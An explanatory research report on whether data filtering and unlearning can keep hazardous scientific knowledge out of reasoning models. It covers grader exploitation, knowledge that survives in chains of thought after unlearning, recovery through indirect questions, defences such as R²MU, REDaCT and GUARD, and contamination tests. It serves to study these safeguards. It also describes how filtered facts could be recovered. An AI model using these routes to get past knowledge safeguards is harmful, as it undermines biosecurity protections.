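An unreliable grader makes training less effective. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly in 10% of attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the grader rewards 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Training can still work if the grader's mistakes are random, since right answers still get more reward on average. But if the grader always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

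When no verifier exists, developers can grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model checks one by one. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a set of science tasks graded this way. A model passes a task if it scores at least 70%, and a separate score gives partial credit for individual criteria. Developers can use the same kind of score as a reward in training.

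Grading with a rubric can catch a missing control experiment or a muddled explanation, but an answer with a fatal mistake can still pass. If a rubric for making an ester has ten equally weighted criteria and only one concerns temperature, a procedure with the wrong temperature can still score 90%, even though the reaction may fail. The person who writes the rubric also has to know the right temperature.

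Another substitute is a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to predict which answers they would prefer. It can grade almost any text and is good at recognising clear, relevant answers, but it can't reliably tell the true boiling point of 1-heptanol from a plausible false one if the people who supplied the judgements couldn't either. With enough training, the model being graded also tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

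Simulators test an answer against rules that programmers wrote. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes. A simulation like this can expose a forgotten step, but not an effect that nobody programmed, such as an impurity that stops a catalyst from working.

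Real laboratory results can reveal such effects, and developers can sometimes use old results as rewards. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* predicts what a protein does from its sequence and other data. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on proteins whose functions were known from experiments. The training made its reasoning shorter and more accurate. But fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have experimentally confirmed functions, and developers can only use recorded results to grade answers to questions that somebody has already investigated.

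### From mathematics to other subjects

The alternative is to train on mathematics and hope that the improvement carries over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. They trained another by distillation on a larger model's solutions to the same problems, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

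| Test | Base model | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

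Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised scores by 15.1 points on advanced science questions but by only 2.6 on medical questions. A likely reason is that the medical questions depend more on recall. If so, the result agrees with Zhao, Hooi and Ng's finding that reasoning helped on factual benchmarks mainly when the model had the information.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on mathematics tests, then multiplying by 100. On this index, the reinforcement-learning model scored about 80 across the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine). Most of that came from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. On the other three, the average relative gain was about 26%, compared with about 176% in mathematics. That would make the index about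 15, so the gains did carry over to science, but much less than one would expect from the index of 80.

The researchers also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than those trained on written examples, regardless of size or model family. These models differed in many other ways, so the experiment with matched copies is stronger evidence about the training method.

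All the tests had known answers, so no model had to predict the result of a new experiment. The base model had also read unfiltered text in pretraining, so its higher science score shows that practice in mathematics helped it use science it had already learned. The score doesn't show whether the model could work out science it hadn't learned.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this chance is

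1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries. A reasoning model that solves it in 60% of attempts looks far better on a single attempt but hardly any better over 200.

The survey by Hu and colleagues describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which base models did catch up when they had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model produce more often the good solutions it could already produce occasionally. Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids that support this view. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the advantage of models trained purely by reinforcement learning by steering the base model on only about 5–12% of tokens, using a small set of signals that could not have carried memorised answers.

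The survey also cites contrary evidence from Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning led models to solutions that the base model didn't produce. The hybrid results also look less decisive for models trained with a combination of methods. For QwQ-32B, which learned from written examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered only about 20% of the advantage. Hu and colleagues describe this combination as the dominant recipe, so the 76% figure may not apply to most reasoning models in use.

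Both sides may be right under different conditions. In artificial tasks, models that had first learned individual skills could learn through reinforcement learning to combine them in unfamiliar problems, while models that had first learned to imitate whole solutions could not. A larger share of the remaining mistakes also came from the individual skills. By this account, reinforcement learning could teach a filtered model to combine familiar laboratory techniques in new ways, but the model would still lack any technique it had never learned.

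For someone trying to recover a filtered fact, the dispute matters less than whether they can check answers. If the base model is right 2% of the time, about four of 200 attempts will be right, and someone with a verifier can keep one that passes. Someone without a verifier can't tell which ones are right, so raising the success rate of a single attempt to 60% is extremely valuable to them, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

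### A proof that software could check

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which showed how far a model can get with a verifier. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed the conjecture to settle whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

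*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence. The conjectured minimum depends on the polynomial's variance and its degree (the largest number of bits multiplied together), but not on the total number of bits.

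A quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an ordinary computer can read one influential bit after another until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without reading many more bits than the quantum computer did.

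PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too. Fourteen months earlier, Aaronson had written that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025).

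An unchecked derivation becomes less reliable as it gets longer, but when the proof-checking software Lean rejects a bad step, the model can try again, so a longer proof mainly takes more time. Aaronson said he believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had verified it and human experts had gone through it. An attempted proof that he had blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

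The proof also needed no new observations. It builds on published ideas from several mathematicians.

A proof that passes a checker can still be hard to understand. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. A proof checker also can't establish that 1-heptanol boils at 176 °C. It could confirm that 176 is halfway between the boiling points of 1-hexanol (157 °C) and 1-octanol (195 °C), but only a measurement can show that the halfway point is the right answer.

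### Proteins that someone had to make

Protein design is a case where a model has strong theory and useful software but no complete verifier. GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test.

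*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the laboratory detected binding in 35 of 322 designs (10.9%), including at least one for each of the five targets. The software had selected all 322 designs, but 287 showed no binding. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory would have to test about 20 to be 90% sure of finding one that worked.

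The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two experiments took place separately, so the comparison is rough. On MotifBench, which scores designs by computer, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. That advantage still needed laboratory confirmation.

The models succeeded much more often when they started from a protein that already worked. In a second experiment, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound their targets. A working nanobody already has many of the features that a designer starting from nothing has to guess.

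Other agents have done better at designing new binders. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, found that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) by Anthropic's Claude bound their targets. Claude used existing protein-design software. Success rates varied widely between the 15 targets, and none of the designs for one target worked.

### Novices at the bench

Even a correct written procedure may not help someone who lacks the practical skill to follow it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

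This is some of the most direct evidence that good written answers don't automatically lead to working results. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit. If the novices had been split into two equal groups and help had doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, the difference would have been statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

The models also date from mid-2025, before most of the progress described above. Newer models might give better instructions or more often work out why an experiment failed. And the trial tested novices, so it is weak evidence of what an experienced chemist could do with the same advice.

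### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, where AI has improved rapidly. They are therefore testing agents on long, messy projects. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

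A lack of laboratory feedback can't fully explain that failure, because an agent doing AI research can run many of its experiments on a computer. The agent gets plenty of feedback on whether its code works, but much less on whether its research question was worth asking. These are early results in a fast-moving field, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Some evidence from biology supports this. According to OpenAI's account, which Turner quotes, two experts in pandemic science gave GPT-6.2 Astra minimal, open-ended prompts and concluded that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats. More detailed prompts might have produced a different result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capabilities compared with earlier models, rather than a distinct step change.

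Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI evaluation that Turner also describes, tests more directly what a model can infer without doing an experiment. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. If the results have stayed private, the model can't have memorised them, so the test separates prediction from recall unusually well. With only 21 results, though, a few lucky guesses could change the score considerably.

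### Laboratories that supply the feedback

The gap should narrow if models can run experiments and learn from the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the time needed for repeated rounds of experiments limits progress in much of life science, and that automated laboratories can remove this limit. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones.

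Scientific American reports that after two months and more than 36,000 tests, the protein's production cost was about 40% below a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal". OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes another project, in which GPT-5 worked on making a routine laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments.

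The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes substantial limits to the first project, whose main results all concerned one protein and one production system. When the team tried 12 other proteins, a common detection method found only six. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents. The feedback had shown which mixtures worked for one protein, but it remained unclear whether they would work for others.

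Laboratory feedback is also slower and less clear than feedback from Lean. With DeepSeek's method of 16 attempts per question, 36,000 laboratory tests would cover only 2,250 questions. A failed reaction may mean that the recipe was wrong or that the flask was dirty. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks built around these problems.

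Even so, fast experiments would limit what a filter can keep hidden. The Ginkgo project averaged about 600 tests a day. If ester reactions were as easy to automate, a laboratory working at that rate would need less than three hours to try all 64 recipes that general chemistry doesn't rule out. The reactions would supply the missing information, and filtering the training text couldn't prevent that.

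## Does step-by-step reasoning bring back unlearned knowledge?

Unlearned facts often come back when a model reasons. They can disappear from a model's answers but remain in its chains of thought, and indirect questions can elicit facts that direct questions no longer do. But an unlearned model was once trained on these facts and may have retained them, whereas a well-filtered model never learned them. These results are therefore weaker evidence about filtering than they first appear.

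### Suppressed or absent

Unlearning is the closest well-studied case to filtering because it has the same goal. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines perfect unlearning as matching the outputs of a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. That retrained model is a filtered model, which unlearning is meant to imitate with less compute.

The survey separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it, for example by training the model to say "I don't know". It also cites growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it in practice. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method cut the model's accuracy on this text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on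 the settings. One round of fine-tuning on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%.

Recovering the knowledge after fine-tuning on the missing text is weak evidence that the model had kept it, because the model could have learned it from that text. But fine-tuning on unrelated text also helped the model recover the knowledge, though more slowly. Unrelated text can't teach the missing material, so the model had probably kept some of it.

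Repeated sampling can't prove that a fact is absent either. A model with a 1-in-200 chance of recalling a fact on each attempt will fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examines questions that models from three families never answered correctly in 128 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the average reward on these questions rose steadily from near zero. This rise doesn't prove that the models already knew the answers, because a model can also guess an answer by luck and then learn it from the reward.

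Reasoning can also help a model recall what it has stored. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, on lookups that pass through several levels of stored knowledge. V3 followed the correct path better with two levels, but R1 did better with four or more. A long chain of thought might therefore help a model recall a suppressed fact without having to derive it.

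### Facts that remain in the chain of thought

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) built the first unlearning benchmark for reasoning models. They started from an existing set of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and added a chain of thought to every answer. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on all of it, then tried to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for answers and chains of thought.

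One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but ignored its reasoning. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, it scored 0.92 for forgetting in its answers but 0.08 in its chains of thought. It still recalled the facts in its reasoning, then left them out of its answers. Another method trained the model to reason its way to uncertainty, which narrowed the gap, with scores of 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for chains of thought.

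Invented authors make a good test because facts about them are mostly arbitrary. Once a model has been trained to forget everything about an author, it knows little else from which it could infer the titles of the author's books, so a correct title in the chain of thought is almost certainly recalled rather than inferred. The model also produced some of the forgotten content when the researchers switched reasoning off or cut it short, which is further evidence of recall.

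R-TOFU also gives an idea of how a model never trained on the authors in the 10% set would score. Before fine-tuning on them, the model's answers already contained about 40% of the wording of the correct ones, compared with 74% afterward. Because the answer score combines word overlap with two other measures, a model without that training could score at most about 0.82. A score of 0.92 therefore suggests a trained refusal more than missing knowledge.

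Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found a similar gap on the WMDP questions. They used the standard method that Rathi and Radford had compared with filtering, which makes a model's internal activity random on the forbidden subject. They also proposed an extension, R²MU, which does the same to the model's chains of thought while training on mathematical reasoning to protect its general ability. The results for a 14-billion-parameter model were:

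| | Correct WMDP answers | Chains of thought that leak | Average on reasoning tests | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| Standard method | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

After standard unlearning, the model's answers were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but almost a third of its chains of thought still leaked the unlearned knowledge. In an 8-billion-parameter model, about a fifth of the chains of thought leaked it.

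Another language model judged a chain of thought to be leaking if the reasoning added relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. A filtered model could do some of this using ordinary biology knowledge, so the judge would probably find "leaks" even in a model that was never trained on the hazardous material.

### Indirect questions

Unlearned facts can also come back through related facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 finding that an unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. Their own benchmark, from August 2026, turns simple facts into multi-step questions with six logical structures. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books.

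They measured forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

Forgetting depended heavily on the form of the question. For one unlearning method on the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 59% on direct questions, 64% on questions that linked two facts in a chain, and 28% on questions with another structure. In a few cases, models did better on multi-step questions after unlearning than before.

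Qian and colleagues also tried three general ways of recovering the facts without giving the model any new information. These recovered between 0% and 96% of the facts that models had seemed to forget when asked directly. For most methods, recovery was often higher on multi-step questions.

However, some of these correct answers may be inferences or guesses. A model that has forgotten that someone named Louis Joseph was French might still guess from his name that he was European. The formula doesn't correct for such guesses. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before unlearning and guessing alone gets 20% right, the formula gives complete forgetting a score of only 75%. A filtered model could make the same guesses, so comparing it with the unlearned model would show how many of the correct answers came from leftover knowledge.

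### Reinventing an algorithm

The closest test of derivation uses algorithms, which do follow from general principles. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn each of 20 textbook algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then set programming problems that required a solution as fast as the unlearned algorithm. The models could run code and revise failed attempts, and they had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

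| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B, with reasoning | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded. Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model, although the two reasoning models had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. The recovered algorithms tended to be simpler. Eleven of the 12 rated easiest were recovered by at least one model, but none of the six rated hardest were.

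The reasoning version of Qwen recovered 10 algorithms, and the ordinary version recovered six. Reasoning training probably helped, but it may have helped the model recall an algorithm, derive it or just write better code. Feedback on failed attempts kept the models working on a problem longer and raised their success rate, but in the researchers' comparison it didn't help them recover any additional algorithms.

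Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, since any leftover memory would only help. That is reasonable but not certain, because unlearning may also have made the models worse at inventing solutions. The models could still write the code when given step-by-step hints, but the hints supplied the idea that the models would otherwise have had to find.

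Another experiment suggests that a model can fail to recover an algorithm even when the knowledge is still in its weights. The researchers did no unlearning and only stopped models from writing the algorithm's name, but success rates still fell sharply. The models apparently relied on the name to retrieve the knowledge.

All three unlearned models were also small by late-2026 standards, so stronger models might recover more. The task suits derivation unusually well, because the model can get feedback from software on whether its algorithm works.

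### Defences and their costs

R²MU, one of the defences that target the chain of thought, seemed to stop nearly all leaks with little loss of reasoning ability, but later tests suggest that it can do so by breaking the model's output. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found that on R-TOFU, 95–100% of the R²MU-treated model's responses to questions about forgotten authors were incoherent, and that the model often never reached an answer. A judge that checks only for leaks would count such responses as successes. The original R²MU results came from WMDP, where the problem may be less severe.

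Maccoby and Wang's own defence, REDaCT, does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the chain of thought sentence by sentence. When it detects a forgotten fact, the software deletes the rest of the chain and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal. In their tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, no forgotten fact appeared in an answer. General performance fell from 0.787 to between 0.771 and 0.786, and responses to questions about forgotten authors took 5.9% longer. But the model still contains the facts, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the classifier.

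*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) trains the behaviour into the weights. Another model rewrites chains of thought that reveal forbidden facts so that they end in uncertainty and a refusal, and the original model learns to produce these rewrites. With 5% of the authors to forget, GUARD scored 0.84 on answers and 0.62 on chains of thought, and average performance on three reasoning tests fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. The method teaches a model how to respond when it would otherwise reveal a fact, which is different from making it ignorant of the fact, so a chain of thought that ends in "I don't know" is weak evidence that the model doesn't know.

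In another September paper, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) remove facts from which a model could deduce a forgotten one. They search the model for paths that lead from such facts to the forgotten one, and choose a small set of facts whose removal breaks every path they found. They prefer to remove facts that the model holds less confidently, to limit the damage to its other knowledge.

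They tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts per model. The results for gradient ascent on Gemma4-31B-Base show why the choice of facts matters:

| Facts removed | Disruption of supporting paths | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Target and selected supporting facts | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

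Removing every supporting fact cut the reasoning score to zero and changed all the nearby answers, although the model's general knowledge score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. Removing only some of them did far less damage but left some paths partly intact. The trade-off was much milder on Qwen3.5-27B, where removing all the supporting facts instead of the target alone raised disruption from 0.799 to 0.963 and lowered the reasoning score only from 0.894 to 0.874.

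The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Average disruption on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A developer who wants to remove a whole scientific subject would have far more than 200. The disruption score measures how well the model still knows the supporting facts, so it doesn't directly test whether the model would combine them.

Filtering may avoid the collapse seen on Gemma, because the developer deletes the supporting text before training instead of damaging a finished model. But the filter still has to remove enough supporting facts, and some of them may belong to subjects the model is meant to know.

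### Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one

Researchers could separate derivation from leftover memory by comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one of the same size, with the same reasoning training and the same limit on chain-of-thought length. Suppose the unlearned model answers 40 of 100 questions about the missing subject correctly, and the filtered model answers 15. Derivation could explain at most about 15 of the unlearned model's correct answers, and some of those might be lucky guesses or come from documents the filter missed. The other 25 would suggest that unlearning had left some knowledge behind.

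The two models would also have to be about equally good at reasoning on other subjects. Otherwise, damage from unlearning could hide some of the leftover knowledge.

None of the unlearning studies above makes this comparison. R-TOFU comes closest, since its model had never seen the invented authors before fine-tuning, but almost none of the facts about them can be worked out by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues considered training a model without the algorithms but judged it too expensive.

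Using the public models from the *Deep Ignorance* study would avoid most of that cost, because they include filtered models and a matching unfiltered one. Researchers could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then give it and a filtered model the same reasoning training. O'Brien and colleagues have already tested another explanation for the filtered models' low scores, that they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice with them, and the filtered model still did significantly worse on WMDP-Bio.

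The data used for reasoning training would also need to be filtered, or it could teach both models the missing facts. The models have only 6.9 billion parameters and might reason too poorly to derive much, so a low score for the filtered model would be weak evidence about larger ones. A high score would be more informative if an audit of the model's chains of thought and training data could rule out that it had recalled the answers from training.

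## How can derivation be told apart from recall and leaked data?

A correct answer at the end of a long chain of thought is weak evidence that the model derived it. A filtered model that gives 176 °C as the boiling point of 1-heptanol may have read the figure in a document the filter missed, picked it up in later training, or guessed it. No single test rules out all of these explanations, but each can rule out some.

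### How a model can be right without deriving anything

**Missed documents.** In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model only on text up to 1913. The model still stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The probable source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The filter relied on the date in the library record, which for a series can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes got through. A filter for hazardous subjects could make a similar mistake if it relied on a journal's catalogue label.

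**Later training stages.** A developer may filter the pretraining data carefully but not the reinforcement learning data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

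**Synthetic text.** Text written by a teacher model trained on unfiltered data can also put a removed fact back into the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, solution fragments and distilled samples can remain after developers delete the exact test questions. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues took the answers for their model's chat training from pre-1913 documents. Apart from a short list of function words, each answer could contain only words from its source passage.

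The question itself can help a model find the answer. In the algorithm experiment by Zhao and colleagues, even the prompts without hints specified what the algorithm had to do and how fast it had to be. This revealed that a fast solution existed, which an inventor doesn't know in advance. Adding a general hint about the approach raised one model's success rate on the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm from 0% to 83.6%.

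Even without multiple-choice options, a model can guess the right answer if it gets many attempts. A model that guesses at random among 64 ester recipes has an 87% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's score with what random guessing would achieve in the same number of attempts.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the fact. A word search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases, so Spiesberger and colleagues converted about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and compared these with questions from two programming tests. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the test question.

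A search of 1% of the pretraining data found duplicates for every question in one test and 76% of questions in the other. No standard method for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The search probably missed some too, because it covered so little of the data. If five pretraining documents contain a fact, a random 1% sample has about a 95% chance of missing all five.

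Training on similar questions can also help a model answer a question. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, but hardly at all on a related test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) says that a model that has seen three school maths questions may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. A user who wants a filtered fact gets the right answer either way, but an evaluator who mistakes a familiar pattern for general reasoning will overestimate what the model could derive in less familiar areas.

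Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, but some tests for memorisation need only the model. In one, described in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), researchers hide part of a test question and check whether the model can restore it. Leading commercial models restored missing answer options from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, far more often than chance would predict. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) cites an argument that nobody can distinguish reasoning from memorised examples without access to the training data, which is somewhat too strong given tests like this.

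This test should work best when the model has to restore a wrong option. A model could derive 176 °C, but nothing in chemistry implies that the question's author chose 3,000 °C as a wrong answer. A model that restores that option has probably seen the question before.

### Surprise at later events

Another test measures how well a model predicts the removed text. Luo and colleagues did this with descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, using a measure called bits per byte:

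surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Their base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events up to 1913 and 1.604 on later ones. Over a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes a later description about 2³⁷ times less probable under the model than an earlier one of the same length. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise around 1913.

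This test can give ambiguous results. A model may assign a high probability to "1-heptanol boils at 176 °C" because it has memorised the sentence, or because it can infer the figure from the boiling points of neighbouring alcohols as it reads. A low probability suggests that the model lacks the fact, but unfamiliar wording can also cause it.

Luo and colleagues also asked their models directly about 1,744 of the events, 1,168 of them from after 1913. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right year and an accurate detail that wasn't in the question. One version of the model correctly answered 6.2% of the questions about earlier events and 0.1% of those about later ones.

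The model's 0.1% accuracy on later events doesn't rule out leakage, because the model also recalled little of what it was supposed to know. If 2% of the later events had leaked into its training data, and it recalled these as well as it recalled earlier events, it would answer only one or two of the 1,168 questions correctly, which is about what the researchers found. A leakage test is informative only if the model can recall facts that are definitely in its data.

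### Planted facts

Researchers can also plant invented facts, often called canaries, in the training data. A model can't derive an arbitrary invented fact, so if it reproduces one, it was almost certainly trained on it. For example, a developer could add unique invented phrases to documents that the filter should remove. If the filtered model can complete one of these phrases, some of those documents got through the filter.

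*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, May 2026) used planted facts to test whether a gap between an unlearned model's chains of thought and its answers shows that the unlearned facts are still hidden in the weights. That is a natural reading of results like those from R-TOFU.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on short biographies of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. The model learned to repeat the biography in its chain of thought before answering. They then applied an unlearning method that targeted only the answers. For each author, they gave the model the first six words of the phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in its chain of thought and in its answer.

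The phrase appeared in 83% of the model's chains of thought but only 60% of its answers. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with a short sentence that didn't contain the phrase, the share of answers with the phrase fell to 37%. The weights hadn't changed, so this share can't be a direct measure of what they contain.

The pattern changed when they repeated the experiment:

| Model | Answers with the phrase | Gap (chains minus answers) | Answers with the phrase after replacing the chain |
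|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, first run | 60% | +23 points | 37% |
| Qwen-based, second run | 68% | +18 points | 100% |
| Llama-based | 100% | −92 points | 100% |

In the second run, replacing the chain of thought made the model *more* likely to give the phrase. The Llama result came from how the scoring software handled missing markers. The model left out the marker that ends the chain of thought in at least 60% of its responses, and the software counted the whole of each such response as the answer. If it had counted them as chain of thought instead, the score would have been +92 rather than −92.

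Li and colleagues conclude that a gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory. The prompt contained only the first six words of each phrase, so the rest presumably came from the weights, and some memory must have survived. But the size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate how much survived. The same caution applies to the gaps in R-TOFU, although Li and colleagues didn't test unlearning methods that also target the chain of thought.

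### Changing a premise

If a model derives an answer from certain premises, changing one of them should change the answer. Suppose a prompt tells the model to assume that 1-octanol boils at 205 °C instead of 195 °C. A model that averages the values for 1-hexanol and 1-octanol should now answer 181 °C for 1-heptanol, while a model that recalls a memorised figure will still answer 176 °C. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs this kind of test with one that rewords the question without changing its meaning. A model that reasons should then give the same answer, but one that relies on memory may not.

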